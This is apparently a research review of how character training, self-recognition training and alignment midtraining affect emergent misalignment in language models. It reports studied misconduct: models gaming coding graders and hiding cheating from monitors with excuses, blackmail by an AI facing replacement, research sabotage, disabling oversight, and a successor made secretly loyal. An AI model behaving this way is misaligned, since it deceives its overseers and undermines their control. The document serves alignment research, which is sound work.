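The strongest evidence that good character training limits the spread of misalignment comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The training conversations covered 12 areas of life, such as health, law and education, and made up 5% of the training mix. The researchers then fine-tuned this model, and a copy that had not had any of this reinforcement learning, on bad medical advice.

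The table shows how far each model's scores fell. The first two tests are about health, and the other three measure alignment more broadly.

| Test | Fall without the reinforcement learning | Fall after rewarding good traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

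Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the one with trained traits changed much less elsewhere. On average, its scores fell by 0.26 less than the other model's on the broader tests, but by only 0.07 less on the health tests. This is close to what we would want from a strong character, since a model that couldn't learn would have kept its health scores too. The result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, who found that earlier safety training made no difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. It also differs from *Alignment Pretraining*, where starting with a better-aligned model did not prevent emergent misalignment.

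The comparison can't show that the good traits were responsible, though. For most of their other experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a baseline with the same amount of reinforcement learning but no special data. Here, the baseline had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They make this point and call the evidence preliminary.

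They already had a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of good traits. Its alignment scores were no better than the ordinary baseline's. Fine-tuning that model on bad medical advice too could help show whether resistance depends on what was rewarded.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did use the matched baseline when they applied pressure through prompts. Across five health tests, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with trained traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to give careful medical advice improved both models by about the same amount. The trained model therefore still followed role instructions, but the harmful one affected it less. This is good evidence that rewarding traits protects against harmful instructions, but it doesn't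 test protection against fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

### When the later training rewards breaking the rules

A test from November 2026 was less encouraging. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses. The researchers included these two because the original model had neither preference and the effect of training was easy to check. The training worked, as the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company afterwards.

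The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the maths format, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and had nearly caught up with it by 120 steps.

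The forum study could not rule out this kind of delay. Rewarding the models for following their constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% by step 120. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted for about as long as the others, so the delay didn't come from that rule, even though it was the most relevant part of the character. Much as with Qwen, going through character training seemed to matter more than which character the model was given.

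The character-trained models' written reasoning also contained more excuses. Before 92% of their harmful answers, it included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife was only a small weapon. This happened with 34% of the original model's harmful answers, and that model often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. The character-trained models apparently retained their rules, but the rules no longer prevented the behaviour. This loosely parallels the negotiators who saw themselves as more moral and made certain excuses more often.

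In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on impossible versions of new programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in further training on the constitution didn't help. But on a set of written tasks with exploitable grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original.

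Other parts of the character survived to different degrees. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, but the character-trained models barely changed. Those models mostly kept their preference for certain cheeses, while their preference for America often faded. However, the same training made every model more likely to take harmful actions when acting as an agent in a simulated company. Giving reasons for the rules in the constitution made little difference to these results.

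These results only partly conflict with the OpenAI study. In both studies, the models learned most of the specific bad behaviour, and the trained character limited some of the effects on other behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues could not properly test protection against emergent misalignment, because even the original gpt-oss-20b showed almost no emergent misalignment after either kind of training. Their rewards were also unusually direct. Half the prompts in the first experiment had the maths format, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating.

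Earlier work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger suggests that character training may help more when it accompanies the risky training. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, they studied models trained never to refuse a request, some of which became broadly misaligned. Training on documents about the intended character and adding questions about character to the later stages reduced this misalignment. Because the character training was partly mixed in with the rest, this is evidence more about preventing misalignment during training than about how well an already established character resists it.

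Birardi's group and Khursheed's both used rank-32 adapters. Given what Drake and Eberstadt found, the same characters might look either more or less resistant under full fine-tuning.

A trained character can also make the remaining misconduct harder to notice. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts of cheating to three monitoring models. On impossible versions of realistic software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the cheating by character-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues also describe a similar experiment from September 2026, in which Colognese and Ward gave models characters that approved of cheating, opposed it or were neutral. When models with the character opposed to cheating learned to cheat anyway, they made more excuses and left more of their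 cheating unmentioned in their reasoning.

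## Experiments that strengthen or disrupt a model's self-recognition

Most of the character-training experiments did not compare character training with other kinds of extra training. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* (another version is titled *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*), but they trained models only to recognise their own writing, which is much narrower than training a character. Self-recognition training prevented emergent misalignment more consistently than unrelated training did, but was no better at reversing it. Disrupting self-recognition made misalignment worse. However, removing the prompt that tells a model who it is made misalignment milder, so a clear identity may also help the effects of harmful training spread.

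### The self-recognition task

In each training example, the model reads a news article and two summaries, one by itself and one by Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model. For an article about a library, the first summary might be "The council will close the library in June to save money", and the second "Library to shut in June; council blames costs, residents plan protest". The user has lost track of who wrote which and asks the model to pick its own. If it wrote the first, the correct answer is just "1". Tests of self-recognition used articles from a different collection, and guessing would be right half the time.

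The self-recognition task bears on character, though it has no moral content, because a finished model normally writes as the Assistant, so recognising its own text mostly means recognising the Assistant's. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries as 22 characters and then asked the ordinary Assistant whether it had written them. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim its summaries (correlation −0.88). In a smaller set of ten characters, the Assistant's average probability of claiming a summary was 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's. But the Assistant was about as confident in claiming summaries by the base model, which has had no post-training, as in claiming its own, so it seems to judge whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did.

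Models may recognize their own text partly by how uncertain they are about the next word. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models are less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats, a unit of uncertainty, in those with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is like choosing among a third fewer equally likely words (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

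Not every model can recognize its own writing, though. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models which of ten systems had written a text, and the models did little better than chance. Choosing between two summaries is easier, but the result is a reason not to treat self-recognition as a sign of deep self-knowledge. Tagade and colleagues take no position on this and ask only whether the training affects alignment.

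### How the experiments worked

Tagade and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. They fine-tuned each model twice, once on harmful data and once on a possible remedy. They put the remedy first to test prevention and second to test reversal. They ran the first stage with five random seeds and continued each run into the second stage, so the results are less likely to reflect a fluke in a single run.

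The harmful data were bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the first two datasets as harmful, so GPT-4.1 was trained only on the third. The main alternatives to self-recognition training were training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice and general-knowledge questions. Each remedy used 2,000 examples, so the amount of extra training was similar, at least by that measure.

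The misalignment score is the plain average of four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- the share of wrong answers on TruthfulQA
- the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected
- how often the model tries to disable or get around oversight in a described scenario
- how often it tries to frame a colleague in order to gain power over a company's resources

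The last two concern what a model is willing to do, but the model has no tools to carry out its plans. The average also mixes very different problems. TruthfulQA depends partly on knowledge, so a model could do worse on it without becoming more malicious.

### Answers to "Who are you?"

Harmful fine-tuning reduced self-recognition to about chance in all three models, although none of the harmful data involved recognising text. It also made the models' answers more varied when Tagade and colleagues asked them "Who are you?" The table shows how often each model gave its correct name or developer, and how many distinct groups its answers formed. The fine-tuned models gave 100 answers per seed, and the originals gave 50.

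| Model | Harmful data | Correct identity | Groups of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Aesthetic preferences | 2% | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 100% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Aesthetic preferences | 57% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Financial advice | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | 95% | 10 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | None | 100% | 2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Aesthetic preferences | 1% | 86 |
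| Seed-OSS-36B | Financial advice | 32% | 60 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Medical advice | 37% | 44 |

An answer joined a group if it closely resembled any member, which tends to produce few, large groups. The 100 answers formed 73 groups, so at least 46 answers did not closely resemble any other.

Tagade and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful fine-tuning destabilizes a good character. The table alone can't establish this, because it includes no models trained on harmless data. Costa and Vicente found that training on secure code also made models answer much less consistently when playing a role, so fine-tuning of any kind may cause some of the scatter. The aesthetic data also consist largely of the assistant talking about its own tastes. A model that has learned to answer personal questions with odd preferences may do the same when asked who it is.

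Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this objection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, and they explicitly reject persona-based explanations. They used the model's activations before harmful training to measure how far 822 user prompts were from the centre of each harmful dataset. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance had no such effect when they made a model evil by prompting it instead of fine-tuning it.

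That correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer. It also doesn't rule out a change of persona. Context counts as evidence in the persona selection model too, so a bad character could appear mainly where a question resembles the training data. Still, the correlation makes the scattered self-descriptions less surprising, and weaker as evidence of a general loss of identity.

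### Self-recognition training as prevention

In GPT-4.1, all four remedies lowered the average misalignment score when applied before the harmful training. Only self-recognition training improved all four measures. Training on correct medical or financial advice made the model less likely to disrupt oversight but worse on TruthfulQA, and general-knowledge training had the opposite effect on both.

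Results for the open models were more mixed. Self-recognition training prevented misalignment best in Qwen on the aesthetic and financial data, and in Seed-OSS on the aesthetic and medical data. On the financial data, correct medical advice protected Seed-OSS best. Training Qwen first on correct medical or financial advice left it more misaligned after risky financial advice than using no remedy. Self-recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse.

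So it came first in four of six comparisons. If the four remedies were equally good, any particular one would do at least that well about 4% of the time:

15 × .25⁴ × .75² + 6 × .25⁵ × .75 + .25⁶ ≈ .04

This assumes that the six comparisons are independent, but they are not quite, because the same self-recognition training preceded all three kinds of harmful data. I think the advantage is probably real, but the evidence is only six comparisons on two models.

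An earlier forum post with the same title describes a control that kept the same format but had the model pick the longer summary instead of its own. This had almost no effect on misalignment in Qwen or Seed-OSS, so the protection did not come just from reading pairs of summaries and answering with a single digit. The control doesn't work for GPT-4.1 because its summaries were consistently longer than Claude's, so it could have learned to pick the longer summary without learning anything about itself.

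Other results in the post make it less clear that self-recognition training strengthens the Assistant's identity. The self-recognition examples began with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a news summarizer, while the harmful examples had a different system prompt or none. When Tagade and colleagues made the system prompts match across the two training stages, prevention weakened in GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Matching the prompts should have helped if the training worked by reinforcing the Assistant's identity.

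They suggest that the summarizer served as a decoy, so that harmful training attached to that identity and changed the usual one less. This is speculative, but it would mean that some of the protection came from diverting the harmful lesson rather than from making the Assistant harder to change. The post measured misalignment only with TruthfulQA, so the experiment would be worth repeating with the paper's other measures.

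Tagade and colleagues also tried mixing models' descriptions of themselves into the harmful data. On GPT-4.1 with the aesthetic data, this worked better than mixing in other harmless examples. They then combined it with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. The combination made misalignment less likely to return under related prompts, such as one telling the model it had no rules to follow. The model also learned fewer of the unpopular tastes, though its preferences were still less mainstream than the original model's. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning less of everything in the data.

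### Self-recognition training as repair

Self-recognition training has no special advantage once a model is misaligned. Training on the aesthetic data had raised GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49, and all four remedies brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08. That fits earlier findings that a little harmless training restores good behaviour. Self-recognition training left slightly more errors on TruthfulQA than the other remedies did (0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.15).

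On Qwen, self-recognition training was the weakest of the four, while training on correct medical and financial advice brought misalignment almost back to normal. Correct advice also worked best on Seed-OSS, though the recovery was less complete. Self-recognition training worked better than general knowledge on that model.

Tagade and colleagues think a remedy works by restoring an ability that harmful training has damaged. They tested this on Qwen with a task unrelated to character, counting the words in a summary. The aesthetic data had made Qwen much worse at counting and the financial data slightly worse, and training on counting reduced misalignment in both cases. The medical data had made Qwen better at counting, and in that case the same training had no effect on misalignment.

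This is a neat test, but the contrast depends on a single dataset. The financial case also fits the theory poorly, because a small loss of counting ability went with a large recovery. Tagade and colleagues suggest that the counting task restored other abilities too. That is possible, but it would make the theory hard to refute.

Repair worked equally well whatever it taught the model, so its success is weak evidence about character. Prevention is more relevant to whether a strong moral identity resists drift, because it at least depended on what the model had learned beforehand.

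### Training on random labels

To test whether a weaker sense of authorship causes misalignment, Tagade and colleagues trained models in the same format but chose the "correct" summary at random. They call this identity-confusion training. It does more than fail to teach self-recognition. If a model gives probability p to the summary it really wrote, its average training loss is

L = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

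The loss is about 1.20 when p is 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training therefore pushes a model that recognises its own writing towards guessing at random.

Adding this training before or after the harmful data made Qwen and Seed-OSS more misaligned than the harmful data alone did. OpenAI's safety checks blocked every GPT-4.1 model that had gone through both stages, so the misalignment of these models could not be measured. Tagade and colleagues take the blocking as a sign of severe misalignment, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the checks detected.

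This experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of the identity explanation, because the researchers deliberately disrupted self-recognition and misalignment rose. If they had only observed self-recognition and alignment falling together, one might have caused the other, or harmful training might have damaged both. The examples had the same format as those in ordinary self-recognition training, and only the labels differed. That matters because Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

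But training on random labels may damage more than the model's identity. About half of the labels are wrong, so the model practises giving roughly 1,000 false answers to a user who needs accurate records. Training on wrong answers in many other domains can cause emergent misalignment by itself. Replying to readers of the forum post, the researchers reported that in early tests GPT-4.1 showed a small amount of misalignment after identity-confusion training alone, as we would expect if the false answers caused some of the harm.

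A better control would use random labels for a question unrelated to the model, such as which summary is longer. If misalignment rose just as much, the cause would be practice at giving unreliable answers. One reader proposed a similar control, training a model to distinguish the writing of two other models.

Even a clear result would be about recognising authorship rather than moral identity. People with a strong moral identity care about being honest or fair, but a model can recognise its own prose without caring about either. A consistently malicious character could in principle be very good at recognising its own writing.

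### Removing the prompt that names the model

One experiment suggests the opposite. When a training example has no system prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's standard template adds one that introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The harmful datasets had no system prompts, so ordinary fine-tuning attached this introduction to every harmful answer. Tagade and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without it and changed nothing else. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

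They conclude that harmful training depends on the model having a coherent character to exploit. Developers who give a model a well-defined identity may therefore also make it more susceptible to such training. In terms of the persona selection model, bad advice from a speaker introduced as Qwen is stronger evidence about Qwen than the same advice from an unnamed speaker.

"Precondition" is too strong, though. Seed-OSS has no default system prompt and still becomes misaligned, perhaps because post-training has built its identity into the weights. A commenter on the post trained Qwen2.5-32B with an empty system prompt and also found emergent misalignment. Removing the prompt could still reduce misalignment, but these results show that the prompt isn't necessary for it.

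The prompt may matter for reasons other than identity. The models trained without it still had it during testing, so their training and test conversations matched less closely than when the prompt was in both. Any text that appears in both, even gibberish, could help a habit carry over. Tagade and colleagues also tested without the prompt and found only a small difference, which is evidence against a simple mismatch as the explanation. But they had not tried a neutral prompt or one with another name, and they said the wording probably didn't matter as long as it resembled the prompt used throughout post-training.

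This result seems inconsistent with the random-label experiment. If harmful training exploits a model's identity, confusing that identity should have reduced misalignment, but misalignment increased. The results may be compatible because random labels altered the model, while removing the prompt altered what the harmful examples implied about it. A model with a firmly held character could resist change and still become more misaligned when every harmful example includes its name.

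### Whether misaligned models describe themselves consistently

Weckauff and colleagues found that misaligned models' self-descriptions are more orderly than the scattered answers to "Who are you?" suggest. They call three Qwen models "coherent" because these described themselves as misaligned, and three "inverted" because these described themselves as aligned despite their harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less sharply. It chose the misaligned description 76 to 95% of the time after training on financial, sports or medical advice, compared with 1 to 14% after training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice.

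Both teams trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. In one study the resulting model gave its correct identity only 40% of the time, while in the other its recorded answers about what kind of AI it was were nearly unanimous. A model may stop naming itself correctly and still describe its character fairly consistently. The difference in methods also exaggerates the contrast. One study asked an open question, which allows many different answers, whereas Weckauff and colleagues offered two options and recorded the majority choice over ten attempts. A model that picked the misaligned option in 80% of attempts would have that option recorded about 97% of the time.

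Another experiment tested a kind of self-recognition by showing each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asking which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

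The invented answer was always the opposite of the real one in harmfulness, so a model could appear to have selective memory just by always picking the more harmful answer. It would get every harmful case right and every harmless case wrong. The test therefore measures which kind of answer a model treats as typical of itself. Tests with neutral news summaries, like those used by Tagade and colleagues, avoid this problem.

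Finally, Weckauff and colleagues trained models to talk about their own nature, either before or after training them on harmful advice about finance, medicine or sports. They used three sets of 600 examples. In one set the assistant claimed to be conscious, in another it denied being conscious, and in the third it claimed to be self-aware and able to reflect on its behaviour.

When models were trained on claims of consciousness before the harmful advice, they gave harmful answers about as often as without the claims, and they rated themselves as more misaligned. When the claims came after the harmful advice, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment fell. But training on denials of consciousness reduced harmful answers about as much, so the claim itself was probably not what helped. The self-awareness examples did not have the same effect, which suggests that the improvement wasn't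 due only to extra training. Both the claims and the denials present the speaker as an AI system reflecting on what it is, and this may have brought back the usual Assistant persona.

Teaching a model to make statements about itself thus seems to prevent less misalignment than teaching it to recognise its own writing. The comparison is loose because Weckauff and colleagues used fewer examples, a higher learning rate and a single random seed, and measured harmful answers to a different set of questions.

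## How well values taught by documents survive later training

Most of the experiments so far gave a model its character through conversations in which the assistant acted out that character. A developer can also train the model on documents that describe the intended character. Several groups tried this in 2026 and followed their models through later stages of training. The values often lasted when the later training was harmless or encouraged similar values. But in the most direct test with narrowly harmful data, a model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI became misaligned like the others.

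Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, which is the bulk of a model's original training, and post-training. The model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen selection. Synthetic document training teaches a model certain facts or values through text that another model has written, such as news articles, research papers or stories. One reason to expect these lessons to last is elasticity, the proposed tendency of a model to revert towards its original training text.

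Whether values survive also depends on the kind of later training. Training is benign if it has nothing to do with the values, such as maths practice, friendly if it rewards them, and hostile if it rewards going against them. Values can survive benign training just because nothing pushed against them, so only hostile training tests resistance in the sense used here.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

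In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving badly.

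The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the values its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option.

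| What the model read | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |

The gap between 9% and 34% is large, but the documents described scenarios similar to those in the test, about 2,800 per question on average. On 1,503 questions without matching documents, the rates were 7% and 31%, so the model had not just memorized the answers. The two sets of questions still had the same format, and the same model wrote both.

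In the last row, documents about misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it surprisingly did better than the model that had read only ordinary text. With the instruction, it showed about half the reduction seen with the good examples. Some of the benefit may come from reading a lot about AI facing such choices, whatever the AI decides. But content clearly mattered when the researchers added the documents only in midtraining. After post-training, those models chose the misaligned option 14% of the time if they had read about good behaviour and 42% if they had read about bad behaviour.

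Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens (words or parts of words) of benign multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the rates they had reached after post-training, whereas elasticity predicts a return to their earlier rates.

This is a weak test for the model that had read about well-behaved AI, because post-training had barely changed its rate and there was almost no change to reverse. The test is more informative for the model that had read about misbehaving AI, whose rate had fallen by more than 20 points in post-training and did not rise again. An earlier draft reported that benign fine-tuning did push models back towards their original rates, so the result may depend on details of the training.

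In the hostile test, by contrast, all four models became broadly misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, using the same kind of adapter as many other studies of emergent misalignment. All three datasets caused broad misalignment in every model, and no version consistently did better. After the financial training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI wrote that as ruler of the world it would impose absolute censorship. The fine-tuned models also chose the misaligned option in the original scenarios much more often than before.

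So a model can start out behaving much better than another, stay that way through a lot of harmless training, and still have no clear advantage once the training examples are harmful. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but a benefit anywhere near as large as the original gap should have been visible.

The arithmetic from the theory of training examples as evidence suggests one reason. Rates of 34% and 9% correspond to odds of about 0.52 and 0.10, so the documents reduced the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 5.2. If each harmful example favours a bad character by 1.01 to 1, the number of examples needed to cancel that advantage is

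ln(5.2) / ln(1.01) ≈ 166

An advantage that looks impressive on a test of behaviour can be quite small compared with the evidence in a harmful dataset, which in this field usually contains several thousand examples. However, the rate of misaligned choices is only a rough stand-in for the probability of a bad character, and the advantage would count for more if each example were weaker evidence.

The documents may also have taught something narrower than a character. They covered deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown, but not giving careful advice. They hardly changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, and post-training removed most of their effect on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. A model could learn from documents that AI systems accept being shut down without learning much about how it should answer a medical question. The harmful examples, by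 contrast, were the assistant's own answers. This difference would also help explain why most character-first experiments, which trained the assistant's answers directly, found at least some protection.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar lack of effect in small models trained entirely on artificial tasks. The data came in two variants. The researchers raised the second variant's share of the original training data from 32.5% to 100%, and aligned all the models on the first variant. The share had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after the models learned it on an easy task. Such models have hardly any character, but the researchers could control the original training data in a way that would be extremely expensive with a full-sized language model.

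### How much harmless training can undo

Benign training is not always as harmless to values as it was in that study. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment with about 340 million tokens of the same documents and a model similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about misbehaving AI, while a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using maths, programming and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

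On the original scenarios, the three copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-weight models. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the copy trained without them. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. Blackmail was a partial exception, since the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best.

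OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more familiar topic, which fits the odd result for documents about misbehaving AI. Most of the conversational scores also improved during the reasoning training, though none of that training was about safety. The values' failure to carry over to other situations, where later training had more influence, was a bigger problem than their erosion under pressure.

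Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a clearer case of values fading. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes, and another on questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows scores on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning.

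| Unrelated examples afterwards | Taught by documents | Taught by questions and answers | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

After 2,500 examples, only about a sixth of the gap remained, and after 5,000 it was no longer significant. During the unrelated training, the version trained on documents became less compassionate, while the version taught by questions and answers became more so. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that differences in structure between the two sets of conversations contributed to this increase. The comparison is also weak evidence about documents as a format, because the version trained on them had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But that version's drop from 76.8% to 47.9% is still large.

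They note that this conflicts with the persistence found in *Alignment Pretraining* and suggest that the order of training could explain the difference. Their model had already been trained to act as an assistant before it was trained on the documents, whereas the other models were trained on theirs first. This is plausible, but when they started with a base model in another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning again greatly reduced its compassion. Quantity may also matter, since even the smallest version of the documents about well-behaved AI came to about 500 million tokens, roughly 100 times as much as the documents about animals.

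Timing can also matter within pretraining, though no single point in training seems best for making values last. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on maths and then compared their safety. With a standard way of generating answers, the safest models had first seen safety data about 20% of the way through pretraining, but with a different method, the safest had seen it from the start.

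### A constitution read in midtraining

The largest of these experiments used a base model with 120 billion parameters. Desiree Cho led the work, which the University of Oxford summarizes in *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the constitution that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and mixed them with good-quality ordinary text during midtraining. A control model was trained on only the ordinary text. They tested the models after midtraining, after ordinary post-training, and then after fine-tuning on school maths problems.

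One test gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone. Models trained on documents about the constitution did so less often than the control, by 18.5 percentage points after midtraining, 18.7 after post-training and 17.5 after maths training, so about 95% of the original gap remained. Post-training made every model, including the control, more likely to blackmail. The models trained on the documents also kept an advantage on safety questions, including new ones unlike those in their training.

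Other gains disappeared during post-training. Right after midtraining, these models held up better when a user pressed them over two turns, handled conflicts between values better, and changed their behaviour less when they thought no one was monitoring them. Cho's team suggests that the documents taught the models what to do by default, but not how to resist active pressure. That is discouraging for the idea of a strong character, which should matter most under pressure. But blackmail scenarios also involve considerable pressure, so the explanation doesn't fit all the results.

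The researchers also asked the models the questions used to detect emergent misalignment. But none of the models had been trained on harmful data, so the answers could show only how they normally behaved, not how well they would resist such training.

Another part of the study could easily be mistaken for a test of whether a central moral identity lasts longer. Cho's team extracted 40 values from the constitution, turned the text defining each one into a list of numbers, and calculated how similar it was to the others. If eᵢ is the list for value i, its centrality is

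cᵢ = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over the other values j

Centrality here measures how closely the wording of one value resembles the wording of the rest, not how important the value is to the model. Values related to honesty had the lowest average, 0.578, compared with 0.632 for a group that included harm avoidance and broad ethics, even though honesty is an important part of good character. Teaching the values in order from most to least central made little lasting difference.

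The study has no control that received the same constitutional material in post-training, so midtraining may not have been necessary. It also used far less post-training than companies do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether such effects survive post-training as mixed. It lists the training configuration and cues in the context among the factors that can affect the outcome.

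### Training that rewards the same values

Anthropic has trained its own models on similar documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a scenario where an AI faces replacement. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm.

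Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasted by preparing four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training in conversation and agentic work, and the other three had first been trained on the constitutional documents. They then gave all four versions reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents started out better and stayed better, and the researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

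This training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, and the researchers chose it because it was the training most likely to reduce misalignment anyway. The result is still useful to a developer, because training on the documents would have been a waste of effort if the reinforcement learning had brought all four versions to the same level. But the result can't show whether the character would hold if the rewards favoured something else. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

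They also found a gap between how a model describes its intended character and how it describes itself. It answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The gap remained after further training on answers that followed the constitution, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A person can likewise describe what an honest colleague would do without caring much about honesty, which is why the moral identity questionnaire asks people about themselves.

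Still, the experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less. Google DeepMind found it harder to turn knowledge into behaviour. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a set of good traits, and early versions could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. In the end, midtraining improved results on most of the four safety tests, while training on example conversations improved results on all four.

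Google DeepMind also spent many weeks on midtraining without seeing a benefit, and the training often damaged the model's abilities. The researchers think it helped to start from a model that had not yet had post-training, which gives some support to the explanation about order, but they did not test this separately from their other changes.

### Documents that change what later examples mean

The best evidence that documents do more than add knowledge comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different values. Both sets of documents recommended the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, clothes and transport, and the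 second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

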